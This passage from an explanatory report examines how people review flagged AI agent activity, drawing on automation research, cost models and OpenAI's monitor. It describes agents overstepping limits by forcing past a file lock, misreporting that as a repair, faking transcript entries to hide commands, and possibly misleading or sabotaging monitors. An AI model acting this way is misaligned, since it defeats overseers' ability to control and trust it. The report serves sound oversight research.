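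METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. They could not question the model behind most of the other agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

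Even the raw transcripts were not fully reliable, because some agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found at least 96 transcripts with faked entries, all of them obvious, small-scale tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". But the automated search for such entries missed several known cases, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. A reviewer who suspects tampering needs records that the agent could not alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

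## Whether the tool should recommend a verdict or act on its own

Once a tool has gathered the relevant records for a flagged session, it can leave the verdict to the reviewer, recommend one, or stop the agent before anyone reviews the session. Designers of cockpits and military control systems faced the same choice decades ago, and some of the clearest experiments come from their field.

### Four stages of automation

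Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The right-hand column applies the stages to the locked file.

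| Stage | What a tool could do |
| --- | --- |
| Gathering | Collect the refusals, the commands that changed the protection, the user's messages and the file's history |
| Analysing | Put these events in order and estimate the probability of a breach |
| Choosing | Propose "probable breach, undo the edit and restore the lock" |
| Acting | Freeze the session and restore the lock |

An evidence display automates gathering evidence and some of the analysis, while a recommendation also automates the choice. The distinction can be unclear. A 95% probability of a breach is formally part of the analysis, but most reviewers would probably read it as a verdict.

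The model also has a ten-level scale, on which higher levels leave the person less to decide. Low on the scale, the computer lists options or suggests one. Further up, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, it acts without consulting or informing anyone. OpenAI's planned safeguard would give the responder a veto with a time limit, because it would pause an agent unless someone dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's check on its coding agent is higher on the scale, because it blocks an action first and brings in a person only after repeated blocks.

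Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A reviewer who is given a proposed verdict looks for a reason to reject it, instead of building a case from the evidence. To judge a tool's recommendations, a company therefore has to know both how accurate they are and how people perform when a recommendation is right and when it is wrong.

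### What happens when advice is wrong

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people in a simulated air-defence task to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid supplied information about each aircraft, a recommendation, or both. All three versions helped when the aid was accurate. When it made mistakes, performance fell more among people who had only the recommendation than among those who had only the information.

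In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found the same pattern among professional pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice has formed can make the danger worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that showed how to respond.

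Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. One likely reason the command display did more harm is that pilots can compare a claim about ice on the tail with how the aircraft is handling, but an instruction to raise the nose gives them less to check. Similarly, a reviewer can check "the user authorised this at message 12" by reading that message, but "permitted, close the case" doesn't show them where to look.

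In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people choose which military units should engage which targets. The participants used an aid that either organised the information or gave one of three kinds of decision advice, ranging from a list of options to a single best choice. The researchers also varied how often the aid was right. Reliable help made decisions faster. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it gave advice than if it organised information. When it was right only 60% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help.

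A tool's mistakes may become harder to catch as the tool improves, presumably because people check it less. Overall accuracy can still rise, since the tool makes fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes may be in the unusual cases that the company employs reviewers to handle.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. As automation increased, people performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but they became less aware of what was going on and performed worse when it failed. These losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions, as a tool does when it recommends a verdict instead of only displaying evidence.

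Some researchers doubt that such results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on how people process information may fail to describe operators of complex systems. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. A reviewer of agent logs also has more time than a pilot in icing conditions, with minutes rather than seconds to respond, and can open the full record. The extra time should make bad advice easier to catch, if reviewers use it.

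### Advice from AI models

In most experiments on AI advice, as in flag review, a person sees an AI model's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

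The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when choosing a verdict. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, people with AI did slightly better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance.

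People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
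| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, the reviewers who most need help would be the least able to reject bad advice. A recommendation would therefore help expert reviewers of forced edits more than auditors of sabotaged research, who could barely tell sabotaged work from honest work in Shenoy and colleagues' study.

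These averages cover very different tasks, and the overall loss is less certain than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Newer AI might therefore have removed the problem.

Later evidence suggests that it has not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included that test, and they may not be typical of the rest. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

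The two analyses' findings on explanations differ. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a reliable difference. In the 2026 analysis, studies in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone. Those studies may have differed in other ways, and a gain over unaided people doesn't show that explanations helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

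Dividing the work between the tool and the reviewer looks more promising. In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two was better alone, when each handled different parts of a task. This too is only an association, and the 2024 analysis had found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In the case of the locked file, the tool could find every message in which the user mentioned the file, and the reviewer could decide whether any of them amounted to authorisation.

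### Showing raters evidence or a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared giving people evidence with giving them verdicts in a task close to oversight. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The study built on research that Bridgers and colleagues described in 2024 about assisting people who rate AI output.

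An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time.

A majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Sending these sentences to people and letting the assistant decide the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

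Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people who judge such uncertain cases. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output, with about 72 people in each. The table shows three of the groups' results on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
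| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Reliably lower than with no help |

Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that reliably raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

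If the two did cancel out, raters who saw the verdicts must have correctly judged only 45% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong. On that rough estimate, showing the verdict would beat showing the evidence only if the assistant was right more than about three-quarters of the time. This fits the study's finding that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But on those sentences the assistant usually did better without a human. A recommendation therefore had little room to be useful in this task, since it also misled people on sentences where the assistant was often wrong.

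The raters' experience also mattered. In a later round, raters who had practised judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. The evidence display no longer made a reliable difference on the uncertain cases, and adding the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help. If a company chooses a display by testing it on new reviewers, that display could make the same people less accurate a few months later.

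The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when the raters were given evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so it may work less well on new ones.

Quotations also help more with checking facts than with deciding whether an agent had permission. A web page can settle a date, but there may be no single log line that settles whether "go ahead" covered the lock. The assistant's quotations were guaranteed to match the web pages word for word, so raters could use them even if they distrusted its reasoning. A review tool could easily do the same by copying log lines instead of paraphrasing them.

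Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel out the benefit of involving a person.

### What security analysts ask for

Analysts who investigate possible intrusions seem to want evidence more often than verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' computer systems for attacks. Over ten months, the analysts sent 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4. About 31% of the queries were about commands, usually what a particular one did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

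Singh and colleagues recommend that tools for investigators show log excerpts and command traces by default and leave out labels such as "malicious". The 4% figure is weaker support for this recommendation than it may seem. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to the company's own systems, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It often lacked the information to judge a case, so the analysts had little reason to ask it to. The analysts were also volunteers, and one sent about 600 of the queries.

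The study didn't measure whether the answers made investigations faster or more accurate. In *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian science agency that carried out the research, describes a follow-up that will use two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

Other security staff express similar preferences. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), most of the 25 practitioners valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was a central concern. Using AI to write reports also carries risks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, found that summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with AI help took less effort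 and were easier to read.

Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* reports on a trial with 148 security professionals, in which those with AI help finished sooner and were more accurate. The trial compared AI help with no AI help, so it doesn't show whether reviewers need a proposed verdict to get these benefits.

### Evidence for and against each explanation

A tool can help reviewers choose a verdict without choosing for them. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*. The tool shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering, and does not recommend an answer or defend one. For the locked file, the tool might show the following.

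| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach | The system refused the edit twice. The agent removed a second lock and never told the user. | The agent had received no written rule about the file. |
| Mistake | The agent checked the settings and described its work as repair. | The second refusal suggested that the lock was deliberate. |
| Permitted | The user had asked for the change and had said "go ahead". | The user said so before anyone knew of the lock. |

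A reviewer who first thought the work was permitted would see the main objection beside the evidence for that view. If the tool had instead recommended "permitted" with an explanation, it might have left the objection out. The table also shows where more information would help, such as who set the second lock and why.

This design still depends on the tool to select and interpret the evidence, and an incomplete list of hypotheses can mislead as badly as a wrong recommendation. For example, if someone had planted instructions in a file the agent read, the reviewer would need a fourth row for that hypothesis. Miller would let the reviewer suggest hypotheses, but this helps only if the reviewer thinks of the right one.

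The table takes longer to read than a single verdict. If it added two minutes to each of the 66 cases in the earlier example, reviewers would need more than two extra hours a day. Few of eSentire's analysts asked GPT-4 for verdicts, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prefer them and that one design may not suit everyone.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues showed raters two complete arguments from the assistant, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. The raters did not over-rely on the assistant, but they did no better than people without help, even when the assistant's own verdict was right. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and the raters may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the assistant to argue both sides. Short lists of evidence for each side might work better than full arguments, but that needs testing.

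### Asking for the reviewer's view first

A company could hide the tool's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict, so that the reviewer has to examine the case before the recommendation can influence them. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing* technique.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such techniques in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these techniques reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

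Asking for the reviewer's answer first also means a recommendation saves little time, because the reviewer has already done the work. The recommendation becomes a second opinion, which may be worth having on a serious case but wouldn't shorten a long queue. Reviewers might also enter a hasty first answer just to see the tool's verdict, or defend their first answer after the tool has correctly contradicted it. Singh and colleagues note that delaying an AI's output can make people rely on it too little.

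A company could limit these drawbacks by hiding the recommendation only when a wrong verdict would do serious damage or the tool is unsure. The tool's uncertainty would have to reliably predict its errors, as it did in Google DeepMind's study. If the tool confidently mistook an early "go ahead" for authorisation, the reviewer would see the misleading verdict straight away.

### The case for acting before a person looks

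A human reviewer can't prevent harm that is over before they open the case. Software can block an agent's command before it runs, whereas OpenAI's fastest published human response to a real escape began about 18 minutes after the escape started, and an agent can delete a database in far less time than that.

Volume is another reason to automate. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI models that review millions of conversations in many languages and explain what went wrong, with quotations as evidence. The models sometimes found problems that users did not seem to have noticed. No team of reviewers could read all those conversations, so most would get no response without automation.

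Software may also be better than people at the judgement itself. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, its automated check caught far more than the human testers did. Sending every command the check would have blocked to a person for approval could have made the agent less safe. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that adding a human decision-maker tended to make results worse when the AI was better at the task.

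But an advantage on one set of cases may not carry over to another. The same check missed most of the forbidden actions in the test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A company that automates a response because software did better in the first comparison may discover the second kind of case only after the software has let it through. Another reason to keep people involved, according to Jain and colleagues, is that a sufficiently capable AI model might deliberately sabotage the checking. A monitor with the power to stop work could then do damage by stopping agents that are behaving properly, as well as by ignoring those that aren't.

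AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, predicts that people will eventually have to confirm any costly action that automated filters trigger. The limit to costly actions matters because blocking a command that the agent can replace with a safer one does little harm, while shutting down a week-long training run may waste a lot of time and money.

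### Comparing the costs

Whether to stop an agent immediately depends on the chance of harm, how serious each kind of mistake is and how well reviewers perform. The following example measures the consequences in hours of work. Suppose a flagged agent has a 25% chance of doing harm, close to the precision of the reviewers' queue in the earlier example. If nobody stops it, the harm takes 100 hours to repair. If the agent keeps running while a reviewer reviews the case, harmful activity during the delay adds 5 hours of repair. The review itself takes half an hour. Reviewers stop 80% of harmful agents and wrongly stop 5% of harmless ones.

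Write *P* for the chance of harm, *L* for the loss if the agent continues, *D* for the loss during the delay, *h* and *f* for the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, *c* for the cost of review and *W* for the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless agent. If an immediate stop prevents all the harm, the expected costs are

stop at once = (1 − *P*)*W*

review first = *c* + *P*[*D* + (1 − *h*)*L*] + (1 − *P*)*fW*

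The table works these out for a cheap and an expensive wrong stop.

| Expected cost | Wrong stop costs 2 hours | Wrong stop costs 20 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stop at once** | **1.5** | **15** |
| Review: reviewer's time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Review: harm during the delay | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Review: harm that the reviewer misses | 5 | 5 |
| Review: harmless work that the reviewer stops | 0.075 | 0.75 |
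| **Review first, total** | **6.8** | **7.5** |

Stopping at once is much better when a wrong stop wastes two hours, and reviewing first is better when it wastes 20. The two options are equal at about 9.5 hours. A company could therefore let software freeze a coding session that a developer can easily restart, but require a person to approve stopping a large training run, even if the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

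The answer also depends on the flags' precision. Without the second automated stage, the flags in the earlier example had a precision of 1.8%. At that precision, stopping every flagged agent would lose about 2.0 hours per flag, even if each wrong stop lost only two hours. Reviewing first would lose about 1.0 hour per flag. Ignoring the flags would lose 1.8 hours, so automatic stops would do slightly more damage than they prevented.

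Reviewers' accuracy matters just as much. Requiring human approval is not necessarily the cautious choice if reviewers can't recognise the harm, and most of the loss from reviewing first comes from harmful agents that the reviewer lets continue. Suppose reviewers performed only as well as the auditors of sabotaged research, who caught 51% of the bad work and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. If a wrong stop meant a loss of 20 hours, reviewing first would mean a loss of 18.7 hours, compared with 15 for stopping at once.

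A company can also pause the agent while the reviewer decides. This prevents harm during the review but delays harmless agents. With the figures above, pausing is worthwhile if delaying a harmless agent loses less than about 1.7 hours. If the delay loses one hour and a wrong permanent stop loses 20, pausing before the review loses 7.0 hours in total, slightly better than the 7.5 lost by reviewing while the agent runs. Pausing doesn't reduce the largest loss, because a reviewer who mistakes a harmful agent for a harmless one will restart it.

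### Automatic stops for OpenAI's customers

OpenAI already stops some of its customers' agents without asking a person first. Its monitor looks for agents that may have misinterpreted the user's instructions when transferring or accessing sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions, and does not show that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The software can therefore stop an agent on suspicion, but the customer decides whether anything went wrong.

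The customer's next options depend on where the agent was running. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that when the system pauses a chat, the user can open the system's findings and compare them with what they wanted the agent to do. If the option is available and the actions were safe, they can let the agent continue, although the monitor may pause it again. If they can't tell whether it should continue, OpenAI advises leaving it stopped. In the example above, that advice would reduce the largest drawback of review, which is that reviewers let some harmful agents continue.

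The person deciding has an advantage over a reviewer at an AI company because they know what they authorised, but they also want the task finished. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt might click through the findings in the same way. OpenAI has not published figures on how often users resume a paused chat or how often they are right to do so.

Stops are more final for software that uses OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that connects other companies' programs to them, because there is no general way to resume a conversation after the monitor stops it. A program drafting a report can probably start again without losing much. One halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new, and someone will have to sort them out. OpenAI can't easily know which of these it is interrupting, so the same rule will disrupt some customers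 much more than others. Limiting the monitor to sensitive data and destructive changes at least concentrates the stops where harm would be serious.

An automatic stop also prevents less harm here than in the calculation. The monitor works *asynchronously*, meaning that the agent doesn't wait for its judgement, so an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. An alert marked as having paused a request confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether the program stopped. The monitor also can't stop every API conversation, because with some settings it only sends alerts, and the system doesn't cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

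The customer's reviewer may have little from OpenAI to work with. An API alert leads to request and response identifiers and sometimes a short description of the type of concern, but not a transcript or an investigation. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI to keep none of their data may get no reason. In ChatGPT, users with that arrangement get no detailed explanation and can't resume the chat. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own records and continue requiring human approval for consequential actions.

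## Reviewing a system that makes its own decisions

A customer who follows OpenAI's advice and approves consequential actions is often judging a decision instead of looking for a fault. So is a reviewer who checks an agent that rules on who may edit the locked file. The reviewer has to decide whether each ruling was good, and the log may not contain enough information to do so.

### Judging a decision

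*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, which have an answer people could in principle find, from prognostic tasks, which involve predicting what will happen. Checking whether an agent removed a lock is a diagnostic task, but predicting whether a colleague will damage the file is prognostic, and people and machines will both sometimes get such predictions wrong.

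A good decision can turn out badly. If an agent gives 100 colleagues access to a file and each has a 2% chance of damaging it, two will do so on average, even if every grant was sensible. A reviewer who opened only those two cases would probably see two mistakes, while a careless grant that happened to cause no damage would never be reviewed. Refusals are even harder to judge, because nobody learns what the refused colleague would have done. Reviewers can judge a decision more fairly by asking whether it was sound given the information the agent had at the time, but the tool then has to keep a copy of that information.

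The system may also have information that the reviewer lacks. Suppose it refuses access to someone who has worked on the project for years, because a staff record shows that her last day is Friday. A reviewer who can't see the record might overturn a sound decision. Another reviewer might know that she has just withdrawn her resignation, which no record shows yet. Both reviewers disagree with the system, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the reviewer or the system lacks information.

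People can trust a tool too much or too little. Besides automation bias, De-Arteaga and colleagues describe *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion in prognostic ones, so people who review predictions may be especially prone to rejecting good decisions.

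### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose the system chooses between two options, such as granting and refusing access, and is right 95% of the time. A reviewer judges the same cases without being influenced by the system, and is right 80% of the time. With only two options, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Write *s* for the system's accuracy and *r* for the reviewer's. If their errors are independent, then

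share of disagreements in which the system is wrong = (1 − *s*)*r* / [(1 − *s*)*r* + *s*(1 − *r*)]

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions, first for that reviewer and then for one whom a support tool has lifted to 97%.

| | Reviewer right 80% of the time | Reviewer right 97% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's errors that the reviewer disputes | 400 | 485 |
| Sound decisions that the reviewer disputes | 1,900 | 285 |
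| All disagreements | 2,300 | 770 |
| Share in which the system is wrong | 17% | 63% |
| Final accuracy if the reviewer always prevails | 80% | 97% |

The less accurate reviewer would correct 400 of the system's 500 errors by overriding it in every disagreement, but would also spoil 1,900 sound decisions. The more accurate reviewer's overrides do more good than harm. Always overriding the system helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system, so a reviewer who is right 94% of the time would make the decisions slightly worse.

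The balance can also shift when the system improves. If a new version were right 99% of the time, it would be wrong in only 25% of its disagreements with the reviewer who is right 97% of the time. A company that measured its reviewers against last year's system might give them too much power to override this year's.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system may still be right to override it. If letting a wrong decision stand is more than 4.75 times as bad as overturning a sound one, even a reviewer who is right 80% of the time should override the system whenever they disagree. Reviewers can also override only when they feel sure. Suppose the 80% reviewer feels sure in 40% of cases and is right in 98% of those, but in only 68% of the others. If the system is 95% accurate in both groups, overriding it only when sure would correct 196 errors and overturn 76 sound decisions in every 10,000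 cases. Final accuracy would rise to 96.2%, higher than either achieves alone.

That depends on the reviewer's confidence matching their accuracy, but people checking an agent's web research became more confident with a new display even when they accepted wrong answers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that involving people tends to lower accuracy where AI exceeds human expertise. The calculation also suggests that this may be partly because people know enough to spot many errors but don't know when to leave a sound decision alone.

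The most worrying errors may produce no disagreement between the reviewer and the system, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. Even if their errors are independent, the reviewer who is 80% accurate agrees with 100 of the system's 500 mistakes. That number rises if both tend to get the same cases wrong.

A high override rate can be a bad sign, since the worse reviewer in the table disagrees with the system three times as often as the better one. A company might check overrides of predictions by asking several experts to judge a sample of cases using only what was known at the time.

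### Hotline workers with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a real system that gave its users wrong scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses records about the family to score each case from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the child will later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the placement risk scored 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

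The county later discovered a fault that had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros where the records contained something else. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

The tool changed which calls the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but their choices came to match the scores more closely. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose recalculated score put them in the group needing approval to close.

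However, they didn't follow the scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. When a case belonged in the top group, they were about as likely to investigate it regardless of the score they saw, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as needing approval to close, and 57% of those marked by mistake because of the fault, so they rejected the label more often when it was wrong. At lower scores, they showed little sign of recognising overestimates.

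Later events support the workers' judgement about the underestimates. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. But closed calls weren't investigated, so this comparison can't show how many at-risk children the workers missed. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and it differs from the original partly because information changed as cases developed.

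De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons workers caught so many errors. Workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct information in the family's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave only a number. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records. Nobody varied these conditions, so the study can't show which mattered most. Workers hired after the tool arrived might do worse.

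### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is an experimental study of human oversight of hiring and lending decisions, carried out for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. According to the European Commission, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany took part in the experiment, which the researchers followed with interviews and workshops.

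EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had an effect. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, participants put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The paper argues that protecting fairness requires more than human checks on AI suggestions.

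The hotline workers may have done better because their system's errors were easier to see in a single case. A low score looks wrong beside a file full of earlier reports. A recommendation to hire one qualified applicant over another can look reasonable even if the system consistently favours men, and the bias becomes clear only across many decisions. Suppose the agent that controls the locked file approves 90% of requests from one office and 70% of equally good requests from another. Every refusal could come with a plausible reason, so a reviewer would need to compare the two offices to notice the problem.

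The hotline workers also had information from outside the tool, and they dealt with real families. Professionals in an experiment can't phone an applicant or ask a colleague. Motives may matter too, since someone who notices a bias may still follow the recommendation if it seems to serve the employer. Professional experience alone can't explain the difference, because the people in both studies did such work for a living.

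Practice with a system does not necessarily help. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment failed to learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it for several rounds and receiving an explanation of how it worked.

The two main studies also measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers departed from miscalculated scores, while Gaudeul and colleagues asked whether oversight removed discrimination from the outcome. A reviewer could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

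### How developers oversee agents

An agent makes many decisions before it produces a result, and the person overseeing it may look at only a few. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the developers were describing work with older agents.

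The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it, and divided large jobs into small ones that they could check separately. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent at work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. When they noticed a problem partway through, some found that correcting the agent didn't work, so they stopped it and started again.

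Review was difficult because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else. They dealt with this by taking shortcuts. The right-hand column of the table shows how each shortcut could fail with the locked file.

| Shortcut | How it could miss the forced edit |
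| --- | --- |
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The agent decided to remove the lock after making the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The edited file works, so the tests pass |
| Skim the agent's output and explanations for problems | The explanation describes the unlocking as a repair |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer doesn't know what the lock was for |

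One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. A match is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but models can miss the same problems.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything. Their participants were experienced and well resourced, and mostly gave agents small tasks. Less experienced people overseeing longer tasks may find the work harder, though they may also take different precautions.

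Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar gap between checking results and checking actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code would show the change to the locked file, but it might not show how the agent got past the lock. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

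People who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, but did not use more safeguards.

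Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Having something concrete to inspect may encourage care, or careful people may inspect more diffs. All of these figures are self-reported. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and other unreliable entries, so the survey may not represent developers in general.

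### Explanations that arrive with the work

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), the Oxford and SaferAI analysis of oversight inside AI companies, describes a further problem with code review. The reviewer receives the agent's explanation with the code, reads it before or alongside the code, and then checks whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. This is *anchoring*, in which information people see early pulls their later judgements towards it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would be affected.

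They inferred this from public documents about how AI companies organise their work. They did not watch reviewers, and they say only the companies have the data to show how strong the effect is. The idea fits the web-research study, in which people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

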